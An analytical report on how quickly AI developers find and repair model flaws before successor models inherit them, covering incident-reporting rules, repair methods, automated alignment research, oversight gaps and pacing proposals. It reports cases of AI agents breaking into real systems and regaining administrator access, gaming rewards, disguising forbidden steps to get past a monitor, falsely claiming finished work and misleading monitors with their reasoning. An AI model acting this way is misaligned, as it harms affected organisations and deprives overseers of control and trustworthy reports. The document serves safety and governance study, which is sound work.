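| New York | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer learns that its model was involved |

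All these reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so none of them limits how long discovery takes, which is usually the longest stage. The January break-in by Opus 4.6 could go unreported for more than six months without Anthropic missing a deadline. Once the companies knew, they moved quickly. OpenAI went public the day after it linked the Hugging Face incident to its agents. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations four days after its review began and published its findings three days after that.

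Some serious flaws may never trigger a report. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A model that gives its successor faulty grades might not meet that definition at all.

None of the three rules sets a deadline for repairing a model. The EU code calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A developer could meet all these deadlines and still be using the flawed model a year later. The European Commission can demand corrective measures or restrict a model, but it has to decide case by case. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does set a deadline for action, but it is a company policy and requires only a pause.

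### Which repairs are fastest

The fastest repair is a patch that leaves the model itself unchanged, such as a new system prompt, or a filter or monitor that blocks certain actions. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt within hours of deciding that something was wrong. Because the model is the same, the flaw can return wherever the patch is missing. OpenAI found that ExploitGym agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, but the July tests had run without them.

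Rolling back to an earlier model took OpenAI about a day. A rollback works only if the developer still has a version without the flaw. It would have done little about the behaviour behind the Claude break-ins, because models from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 had all attacked real targets.

Retraining takes anything from days to months, depending largely on how early staff find the flaw. In the February case, Mythos Preview had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and to pile on disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to a saved copy from three days earlier, changed the training tasks and resumed. Going back to a saved copy means repeating all the training since the flaw entered:

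**time from flaw to repaired model ≈ 2 × time to find + time to diagnose, decide and fix the training tasks**

Each day's delay in finding the flaw therefore uses up two days, unless the developer uses more chips to repeat the training faster. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to cheat on its tasks, and Anthropic did not detect this until late in training, when going back would have cost much more.

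Fixing the training tasks can take longer than the training itself. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt the system and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty. After the July discoveries it paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was also on hold then. These pauses made the repairs slower, but they also delayed the next models, which gave the companies some extra time to work.

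Retraining may reduce a flaw without removing it. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks better training tasks probably explain the improvement, but is cautious about how well the simulation predicts behaviour in real systems.

Removing work a model has already contributed is the hardest repair to finish, because staff first have to find all of it. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. This was urgent because, the day before, agents running on a different internal model had found keys and code the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

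OpenAI also had to shut down models based on the flawed one. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down the whole family of research models, and two days later it stopped all training and use of models derived from the one behind the break-in. On 29 July it shut down another version that it had missed. Containment therefore took ten days from the alert, even though staff can search for accounts, files and model versions by name.

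Data and grades are much harder to trace. In the few days the sycophantic GPT-4o was in use, people rated its answers, and OpenAI had just begun using such ratings as a training reward. Some of the positive ratings would have rewarded flattery. To keep them out of the next model, staff would have to know which version wrote each answer, discard the affected ratings, and check whether any later training had already used them.

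## Whether safety work speeds up as much as development

AI that speeds up research can also help people find and fix flaws. If it doubled the speed of both development and repair, the 150 days available in the earlier example would become 75, and the 135 days needed would become 67.5. The margin would fall from 15 days to 7.5, but the repair would still come in time. Faster development is therefore safe in this respect as long as the time needed shrinks by at least the same factor as the time available. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* gives a more general condition, that safety work has to outpace capability progress at every stage or else hold it back.

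### Faster review and diagnosis

Anthropic estimated that the automated Claude reviewer it uses to check code changes would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website before they reached users. Bugs caught at this point need no later repair. The result is impressive because skilled engineers had written the code and missed the bugs. But the estimate covers only bugs that caused noticeable trouble, and a fault in grading code that causes no obvious trouble could be harder to catch.

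AI can also speed up diagnosis. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. However, the crash was obvious and Claude could quickly tell whether a change had stopped it, which isn't true of a problem like a model's habit of overstating test results.

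Speeding up one step can move the delay to the next. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that defenders now have more trouble patching flaws than finding them.

### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, could speed up too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models.

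Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score from a separate program. Agents could also build on each other's results. Before each training run, a monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.

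Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. For each one,

**share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)**

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises a method that does poorly on one benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

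| Behaviour to correct | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Stating something the model knows to be false | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Revealing private information | 57% |
| Seeking unnecessary power | 41% |
| Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
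| Hiding uncertainty | 39% |
| Agreeing with users' false beliefs | 26% |

For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because only they could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a developer can afford many more attempts.

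In the test most relevant to a successor, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only write training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This suggests that a developer might repair a known, measurable flaw in days. However, Sonnet 5 tuned its solution to the same automated audit that produced the scores, and the audit covered only the ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether such repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

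Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded those attempts. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Others copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden step to get past the monitor. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the cases, so the count may omit cheating that the model fails to detect in its own work.

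Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that a benchmark or automated audit can measure. The agents can start only after somebody has discovered a flaw and built a test for it, so they do little to shorten the search for unknown flaws. Progress may also be slower on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. In the experiment, five agents shared 150 attempts, or 30 rounds. If each round required a three-day test, the same search would take 90 days, unless the developer ran more tests at once. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability.

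### Safety results that are hard to check

Much alignment research is ordinary experimental work. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that people have a good record of judging normal science and should be fairly optimistic about judging this kind of research too. Other kinds may be harder to judge. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes are safe to learn from. For example, a developer can run a model's code to learn whether it is good, but it would be unsafe to give the model a chance to seize control of a data centre just to see whether it does.

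*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how automated safety research could mislead a developer even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. People have to judge safety from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and they can systematically misjudge what it shows. If training rewards research that human reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.

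Scientists usually correct such errors over time. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But AI developers may discover an error in a safety assessment too late, when the misaligned model is already in use and helping to assess its successor.

Even correct results can support a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose a safe model would pass all of ten tests, while a scheming one (one that secretly pursues its own goal) would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, someone who starts with even odds and sees ten passes should put the chance of scheming at about 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets a scheming model pass every time, the chance of scheming rises to about 9%. Bowkis and colleagues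 expect automation to make this worse, because agents with the same weights and training tend to make the same mistakes and can produce far more papers for people to combine.

Nobody has measured how often such hidden errors occur, but current models do misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished. They acknowledge that many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch.

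*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) also expects automation to favour capability research. A coding benchmark gives an automated researcher a clear score to improve, and a model can't fake high performance on it. Lermen says alignment research mostly lacks such scores. The August experiment shows that some safety problems have them, but a good score means less if the model knows it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview's internal activity showed awareness of being tested in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%.

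An automated checker can help only if people have reason to trust it, and Lermen points out that building a reliable, aligned overseer is itself a goal of alignment research. If a flawed model checks itself, or a closely related model checks it, the checker may share the flaw. A checker can also be misled, as when Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's new monitor.

### What widens and narrows the oversight gap

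Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand researchers reading for 40 hours a week could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. Most of the output would be routine reasoning that nobody needs to read, so the ratio exaggerates the problem, but people would still depend on AI to choose what they see.

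Chan and colleagues list ways in which automation could narrow or widen the oversight gap, the shortfall in oversight of AI development.

| Narrows the gap | Widens the gap |
|---|---|
| AI tools may check work better or more cheaply than people | People may find AI results and errors harder to understand |
| Developers can monitor agents continuously, which human staff would not accept | Companies may employ fewer researchers who could do the checking |
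| More capable AI may make fewer errors than people | Researchers may lose their hands-on knowledge of the code |
| Researchers may have more time to check | Time pressure may make people careless |

A company does not have to use its extra capacity for oversight. Its researchers might spend the time they save on building more capable models, and its managers might decide that more checking costs too much.

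Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects, including one of how long flaws stay hidden. A company would regularly and randomly sample AI-written code, data analyses and training logs. For each item, it would record who reviewed it, what defects it had, how serious they were and when somebody found them. It would then report the share of items with defects and how long those defects took to find. These figures would leave out defects that nobody finds. Chan and colleagues expect this measure to be the most laborious of the oversight measures to set up.

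Companies could also tell an AI to sabotage research in a test environment and count how often their normal checks catch the sabotage. They could ask each team how much AI speeds up its work, then compare the answers from safety teams with those from other research teams. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues thought it was unclear whether AI helped safety teams as much as others.

### Fewer human comments per line of code

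Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining human attention in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a code change as reviewed if a person other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks, and also counted the comments people left on particular lines. By the second quarter of 2026, AI coding tools left detectable traces in 17% of submitted changes, but the true share of AI-assisted changes is higher because many tools leave no trace.

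| Type of change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI detected | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| From very high-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

People still reviewed most changes from accounts that were not high-volume, but they left less than half as many comments per line. Reviews of high-volume accounts' changes fell largely because the mix of projects changed. In repositories that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026.

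The published rates imply that people's monthly comments, excluding those from high-volume accounts, rose from about 20,000 in March 2024 to 37,000 in June 2026. But the code under review rose from 5 million lines to 21 million, partly because more projects were active.

Fewer comments per line are what one would expect if the volume of code were growing faster than people's ability to read it, but they don't prove that reviewers understand less. The newer code may include more routine files, or automated reviewers may already have pointed out the obvious problems. Frontier companies may also review code differently from open-source projects.

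If people understand less of the code, they may take longer to diagnose its faults. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code.

### Audits of what researchers understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which researchers have to show they understand what they build. An outside auditor would choose a piece of work, such as a new dataset or a change to training, and question the people responsible at short notice for about 90 minutes. Those questioned could not use AI to answer. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it, including release for internal use, until somebody could.

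In one fictional example, a team builds a system that runs training experiments and automatically passes the best model to other teams. The team leader says the system excludes runs that stop early, but it actually fills in their missing scores with the median score of completed runs, so it could choose an unfinished model. The team fails an audit, even though people had reviewed every change and all the automated tests had passed.

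The auditors would not need to examine everything. If a share f of all work would fail an audit, then

**chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, the company would need 17 audits if the failure rate is 25% and 90 if it is 5%.

An audit tests whether a team understands its work, so a team with a mistaken analysis can pass if it can explain what it did. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried the method at a frontier company. They estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from staff. The audits could speed up later diagnosis by ensuring that somebody understands the work, and a failed audit could leave more time to fix mistakes by delaying the successor.

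### Which parts of needed time get shorter

The evidence that AI speeds up repair is strongest for flaws that people already know about and can measure. AI also speeds up diagnosis when it can reproduce the fault. It is less clear that AI shortens the search for subtle flaws or the time managers take to act.

| Stage | AI is likely to shorten it if | AI may lengthen it if |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The flaw causes a visible failure or resembles a known bug | The flaw is rare, the checker shares it, or people have too much output to review |
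| Diagnosing | AI can reproduce the fault and test possible causes | Nobody understands the code, or the flawed model supplies a convincing wrong explanation |
| Deciding | AI gathers evidence that managers can check | Managers receive too many alerts or can't tell which evidence to trust |
| Repairing | A good benchmark exists and each attempt is quick to test | Each test takes days, or the model recognises the test |

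Suppose progress becomes twice as fast, cutting the available time in the earlier example from 150 days to 75, and AI makes diagnosis and repair five times as fast. Diagnosis then takes 5 days and repair takes 6, but finding the flaw still takes 70 days and deciding still takes 10. The total is 91 days, so the repair comes 16 days late. Staff could finish the repair in time if they found the flaw in 54 days instead of 70.

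## Calculating the time left over, with worked examples

Estimating a margin takes five numbers: the time available today, the part of it that stays fixed, the further speed-up in AI research, the time people need to find and repair a flaw, and the share of that time AI can shorten. Some of these numbers come from published records, and the rest are assumptions.

### An illustration in round numbers

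Suppose a successor takes in a model's flaws six months after staff first use that model. Two of those months are fixed, and the other four shrink as research gets faster. People need three months to find and repair a flaw. All these numbers are assumed. Then

**margin = fixed part + shrinkable part ÷ further speed-up − needed time**

| Further speed-up | Available time (months) | Needed time (months) | Margin (months) |
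|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today's pace) | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 | 3 | −0.6 |

The first doubling removes two months. All later speed-ups together can remove at most two more. The margin reaches zero when

**further speed-up = shrinkable part ÷ (needed time − fixed part)**

Here that is 4 ÷ (3 − 2), or 4. The formula applies only to flaws that take between two and six months to fix. People can finish a shorter fix in time at any research speed, but a longer one would be too late even today.

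The calculation assumes that the company uses all its extra speed to train successors sooner.

### Replacing the assumed numbers

Mythos 5 came out 105 days after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. If we assume staff used Mythos 5 internally for 42 days before its release, that leaves 63 days to fix a flaw that enters through grades at the end of training.

The examples below have to assume a length for the fixed part, and they use 21 days, the same one-third share as in the illustration. The best public estimate of a full training run, about three months, is longer than the whole 63 days, so at least some of Mythos 5's training probably overlapped with earlier work. METR's public assessment of Anthropic doesn't help either, since Bot Mutiny notes that it gives no acceleration figures for individual stages of training.

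Forethought's middle estimate for the first day of full automation is four times the old pace. Anthropic already moves at about twice the old pace, so reaching that estimate would take a further speed-up of about 2. A further speed-up of 10 would mean about 20 times the old pace, which is above Forethought's range. Research could still speed up somewhat, because METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

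The time needed to notice and fix a mistake ranges from 5 days for the flattering version of GPT-4o to at least 212 days for the January break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6. The second total is the 182 or more days before anyone noticed plus an assumed 30 for diagnosis, decisions and repair.

Another case falls between these. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch. The increase did not seem especially alarming, and the habit grew. After GPT-5.4 made it worse, staff found that a "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of its uses of "goblin". Training for that personality had rewarded metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread to answers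 given without that setting.

OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, at least 105 days after it first clearly saw the pattern. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. That model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, so its margin was negative. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress the habit.

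| Flaw | Needed time (days) | Margin today, 63 days available | Margin at a further 2×, 42 days available | Margin at a further 10×, 25 days available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o | 5 | 58 | 37 | 20 |
| Degraded Claude answers | 38 | 25 | 4 | −13 |
| Goblins | At least 105 | −42 at best | −63 at best | −80 at best |
| Claude break-in from January | 212, of which 30 assumed | −149 | −170 | −187 |

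The table applies Anthropic's schedule to flaws from two companies, so it does not describe what happened to each successor. The degraded answers came from bugs that a successor could not have learned, so that example shows only how long such a repair can take.

Further speed-up changes the outcome only for the 38-day repair, which becomes too late at a speed-up of about 2.5. The flattery would be fixed in time at any speed, and the repairs for the goblins and the break-in already come too late at today's pace. When a repair is already too late, a faster schedule mainly increases the number of models affected. If a new successor inherited the January flaw every 63 days, three would have it before the repair was ready on day 212. With a new successor every 42 days, five would have it, and with one every 25 days, eight would.

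### When AI shortens detection but not decisions

AI can also reduce the needed time, but only for some stages:

**needed time = part AI cannot shorten + remaining part ÷ AI's speed-up of that work**

If AI became extremely fast at both research and repair, the time available for repairs would shrink to its fixed part, which is two months in the illustration. The time needed would shrink to the part AI can't shorten. A company whose managers take one month to decide would always have time left, but one whose managers take two and a half months would eventually be late, however good its AI was at finding flaws.

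The next table assumes that AI makes finding a flaw ten times as fast and leaves every other stage unchanged. It also assumes that research is twice as fast as today, so 42 days are available. For the last three flaws, the time for everything else includes an assumed 30 days to repair the model, because stopping a test does not repair it.

| Flaw | Finding (days) | Everything else (days) | Needed time with faster finding | Margin before | Margin after |
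|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded Claude answers | 27 | 11 | 14 | 4 | 28 |
| Claude break-ins found in July | 84 | 30 | 38 | −72 | 4 |
| Claude break-in from January | 182 | 30 | 48 | −170 | −6 |
| OpenAI's agents | 14 | 84 | 85 | −56 | −43 |

Faster detection would have made a large difference at Anthropic, but not with OpenAI's agents, where most of the delay came after staff had seen the problem.

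The goblin case is similar. Codex helped staff compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. They quickly noticed one reward that scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. But OpenAI traced the cause only months after its first check, when the habit had already become worse in GPT-5.4. A faster tool would have saved little time unless someone had decided to use it sooner.

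Even at Anthropic, nobody was looking for the problem during much of the time counted as detection. The July search took about a day, so making it ten times as fast would have saved very little. Searching continuously could have saved most of the 84 days before that search began. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of its evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The tenfold figure in the table therefore assumes that managers keep such monitoring running and that staff act on its alerts.

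Hurrying a search can also make it less thorough. Anthropic relied on AI agents for the July search, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and the agents missed the January break-in.

Outsiders can't easily estimate how much faster a company's detection is becoming. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through the review, according to Bot Mutiny.

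### Progress made during a detection delay

The margin misses part of the problem when a company takes larger steps instead of training successors sooner. A second measure converts a delay into the amount of progress that happens while nobody knows about the flaw:

**progress during the delay = length of the delay × progress multiple**

The multiple here compares the current pace with the old one, so it has to include the acceleration that has already happened. It is 1.9 today, so a further doubling would bring it to 3.8, and a further tenfold speed-up would bring it to 19.

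The table gives the progress made during each delay, in months at the old pace.

| Time before anyone noticed | Old pace | Today, 1.9× | Further 2×, 3.8× in all | Further 10×, 19× in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (flattering GPT-4o) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 27 days (degraded Claude answers) | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 17 |
| 84 days (Claude break-ins found in July) | 2.8 | 5.2 | 10.5 | 52 |
| 182 days (Claude break-in from January) | 6 | 11 | 23 | 114 |

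At today's pace, a flaw that stays hidden for six months is present during about 11 months' worth of progress. METR would not have been surprised by multiples from 1.3 to 3, which would give 8 to 18 months. These are gains on well-specified tasks, and abilities that are harder to test may have improved more slowly.

If research speeds up, people would have to find flaws faster by the same factor to keep the progress made during a delay from growing. A search that took 182 days at the old pace would have to take 96 days now, and 48 if the pace of research doubled again.

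### Which input changes the margin most

The 38-day repair at a further speed-up of 2 is a useful starting point because its 4-day margin is close to zero. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Margin (days) | Difference (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available today | 63 to 105 days | 4 to 25 | 21 |
| Fixed part (assumed) | 0 to 42 days | −6.5 to 14.5 | 21 |
| AI's help with finding the flaw (assumed) | None to ten times as fast | 4 to 28 | 24 |
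| Further speed-up (assumed) | 10 to 1 | −13 to 25 | 38 |
| Needed time | 212 to 5 days | −170 to 37 | 207 |

The needed time has by far the largest effect on the time left over, because a flaw can stay hidden for any length of time. A speed-up can remove at most 42 of today's 63 days, since the other 21 are fixed.

The needed time ranges from 5 to 212 days because flaws differ that much, while the range for the speed-up reflects uncertainty about the future. So for a known kind of flaw that reliably takes about 38 days to fix, the speed-up matters more than any other input in the table.

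The fixed part matters more as research gets faster. At a further speed-up of 2, raising it from 0 to 42 days adds 21 days to the margin. At a speed-up of 10, the same change adds 38 days, because almost none of the other available time is left. A company that cuts a fixed review to keep up with a competitor therefore loses more of its remaining time the faster its research gets.

Rules could change the available time by much more than the range in the table. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes barring companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finishes training, which could add about 270 days.

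### Common errors

Today's acceleration is easy to count twice. The 63-day interval comes from 2026, after Anthropic had already sped up, so it already includes that acceleration. Dividing the 42 shrinkable days by 1.9 because progress has become 1.9 times as fast would wrongly cut the available time by 20 days, to 43. A forecast that compares the future with the old pace has to be divided by today's multiple before it goes into the margin formula. The second measure does need today's acceleration, because it starts from the old pace.

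Dividing the whole interval by the speed-up is also wrong. At a further speed-up of 10 it would leave 6 days instead of 25.

Another error is to treat labour uplift as the progress multiple. Suppose a company expects AI to make its staff four times as productive as they are today. Putting 4 into the formula gives 31.5 days, too short for the 38-day repair. But under Redwood Research's formula, fourfold labour makes algorithmic research only 2.14 times as fast if computing power for experiments stays fixed. If better algorithms used to supply two thirds of progress, and progress has since doubled entirely because of them, they now supply five sixths. The further progress multiple is then ⅚ × 2.14 + ⅙, or 1.95, which gives 42.5 days, enough for the repair.

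Computing power can grow along with labour. In an example by Kwa, a labour uplift of 3.5 doubles the speed of research, and with eight times as much computing power as well, the total speed-up is 5.1. This calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so it probably overstates how much faster capabilities would advance.

An average repair time can hide a flaw that will be fixed too late. Suppose a model has ten flaws and 42 days are available to fix them. Nine flaws take 5 days each and one takes 212, so nine repairs finish 37 days early and one finishes 170 days late. Yet the average is about 26 days, which suggests a margin of 16 days. The nine early repairs don't keep the tenth flaw out of the successor, so the calculation has to be done separately for the flaw that takes longest to surface.

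## Rules that would keep time for correction

Existing legal reporting deadlines start only when a developer knows about an incident, so they add no time to fix mistakes. A rule that adds time has to delay something earlier, such as the use of new models in research, the supply of computing power or the approval of the next training run. Since July 2026, several groups have proposed such rules under the name "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how soon companies develop more capable AI. The proposals differ in how much time they would add and how easily outsiders could detect violations.

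### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. According to the text reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they made this request because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow all of them together.

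OpenAI endorsed the idea. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, the company said it expected that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already paused the company's training after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate among themselves and described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

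The signers left open which rule the new tools should enforce. About a week later, the AI Futures Project published four options for the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*.

| Rule | Effect on available time | How someone would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause, with all computing power serving outside customers | No successor while the pause lasts | Auditors look for any training at all |
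| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and published safety research | Slower progress, but no minimum gap between models | Auditors check how the company uses its chips |
| Nine-month lag before a model may do AI research | Up to about 270 more days | Auditors check what staff use newer models for |
| Cap on assessed risk | A delay whenever assessors judge the risk too high | Assessors estimate the risk from inside the company |

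The forecasters suggest starting with the simplest option and moving down the list, but choosing either the shares or the lag, not both. They regard the pause as a stopgap. Even during a pause, a company's human staff could make existing models cheaper to run, and a company that expected the pause could generate training data in advance.

### A nine-month wait before a model does research

The lag most directly affects the time available to fix mistakes. A company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. It could sell the model to customers during those nine months, so the public would usually get each model before the company's own researchers did. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave its own researchers access first.

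Suppose a model goes on sale as soon as its training ends, and researchers may use it from day 270. On the 2026 schedule, its successor inherits its flaws 63 days later, so the available time is 333 days. The January break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 needed at least 212 days to find and repair, so the repair could have been ready about 121 days before the successor inherited the flaw instead of 149 days after.

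These extra months help only if the flaw can be seen outside research. Ordinary testing could reveal a tendency to attack real systems. But a habit of overstating the results of training experiments might stay hidden until researchers first gave the model experiments to run, on day 270, which would leave them the same 63 days they have now. The lag also doesn't help with a fault in the training system, such as the one that gave grading code access to Mythos Preview's reasoning, because that fault can reach the next model even if no AI works on it.

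Regulators would also have to define when training ends. Mythos Preview went through more reinforcement learning after staff began using it. The February version would qualify for research by late November 2026, and the version partners received in April would qualify by early January 2027.

A nine-month wait puts a model further behind as research gets faster. At the old pace, a nine-month-old model is nine months of progress behind the newest one. At 1.9 times that pace, it is behind by what used to be 17 months of progress, and at four times, by 36 months. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because the rule has the most effect when takeoff is fast and therefore more dangerous. People who doubt that takeoff will be fast have less reason to object, since they would expect the rule to change little.

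A rough calculation suggests that using an older model slows research more when AI helps researchers more and improves faster. Suppose AI now gives researchers a labour uplift of 2, and the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every nine months. A nine-month-old model then gives an uplift of 1.5, and by Redwood Research's formula algorithmic research runs about 15% slower than it would with the newest model. If the uplift is 10 and the gain doubles every five months, a nine-month-old model gives an uplift of only 3.6, and research runs about 43% slower.

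The forecasters also simulated the lag with their AI Futures Model. Progress under the lag was faster than under minimum compute shares while AI was less capable, and slower once AI was more capable. The lag would also postpone the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor.

Enforcement depends on what counts as AI research. An auditor can easily classify a log of a model rewriting training code. It is harder to classify a model's work when it speeds up the company's general data software or explains a statistics paper to an engineer, though both also help with research. The forecasters think auditors could learn to tell what counts with some practice, but nobody has tried this yet. The definition would have to include generating training data and grading answers to close the routes by which flaws spread.

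Safety teams would lose the newest models as well, unless the rule exempted them. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would give up the exemptions if companies could exploit them too easily. In an earlier example, AI help with diagnosis and repair cut the needed time from 135 days to 91. Losing all of that help would add 44 days to the needed time, far less than the 270 days gained, and safety teams could still use older models. The loss would be more serious if companies had to monitor a new model with one nine months older, because the new model might easily fool the older one.

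### Minimum shares of computing power

Another rule would limit how a company uses its chips. For example, at least 70% of computing power would have to serve outside customers, and at least 25% would have to go to safety research that the company publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, including training, experiments and running AI researchers. In their simulation, the forecasters assumed that safety research would also produce some capability gains, worth another 5%.

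Suppose the computing power a company spends on capabilities falls from 60% of its total to the equivalent of 10%. By Redwood Research's formula, a sixfold cut in experiments would slow algorithmic research to about 45% of its previous speed. If AI does nearly all the work, the company can also run only a sixth as many AI researchers, and research would slow to about a sixth of its previous speed. The 42 days of today's interval that depend on research speed would stretch to 94 days in the first case and 252 in the second, so the available time would rise from 63 days to 115 or 273.

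However, the company could use its small remaining share to train frequent successors, each slightly better than the last. A flawed model could then grade answers for its successor within weeks, as it can now. The flaw would spread through less capable models, which would limit the harm, but people would not have any longer to find it.

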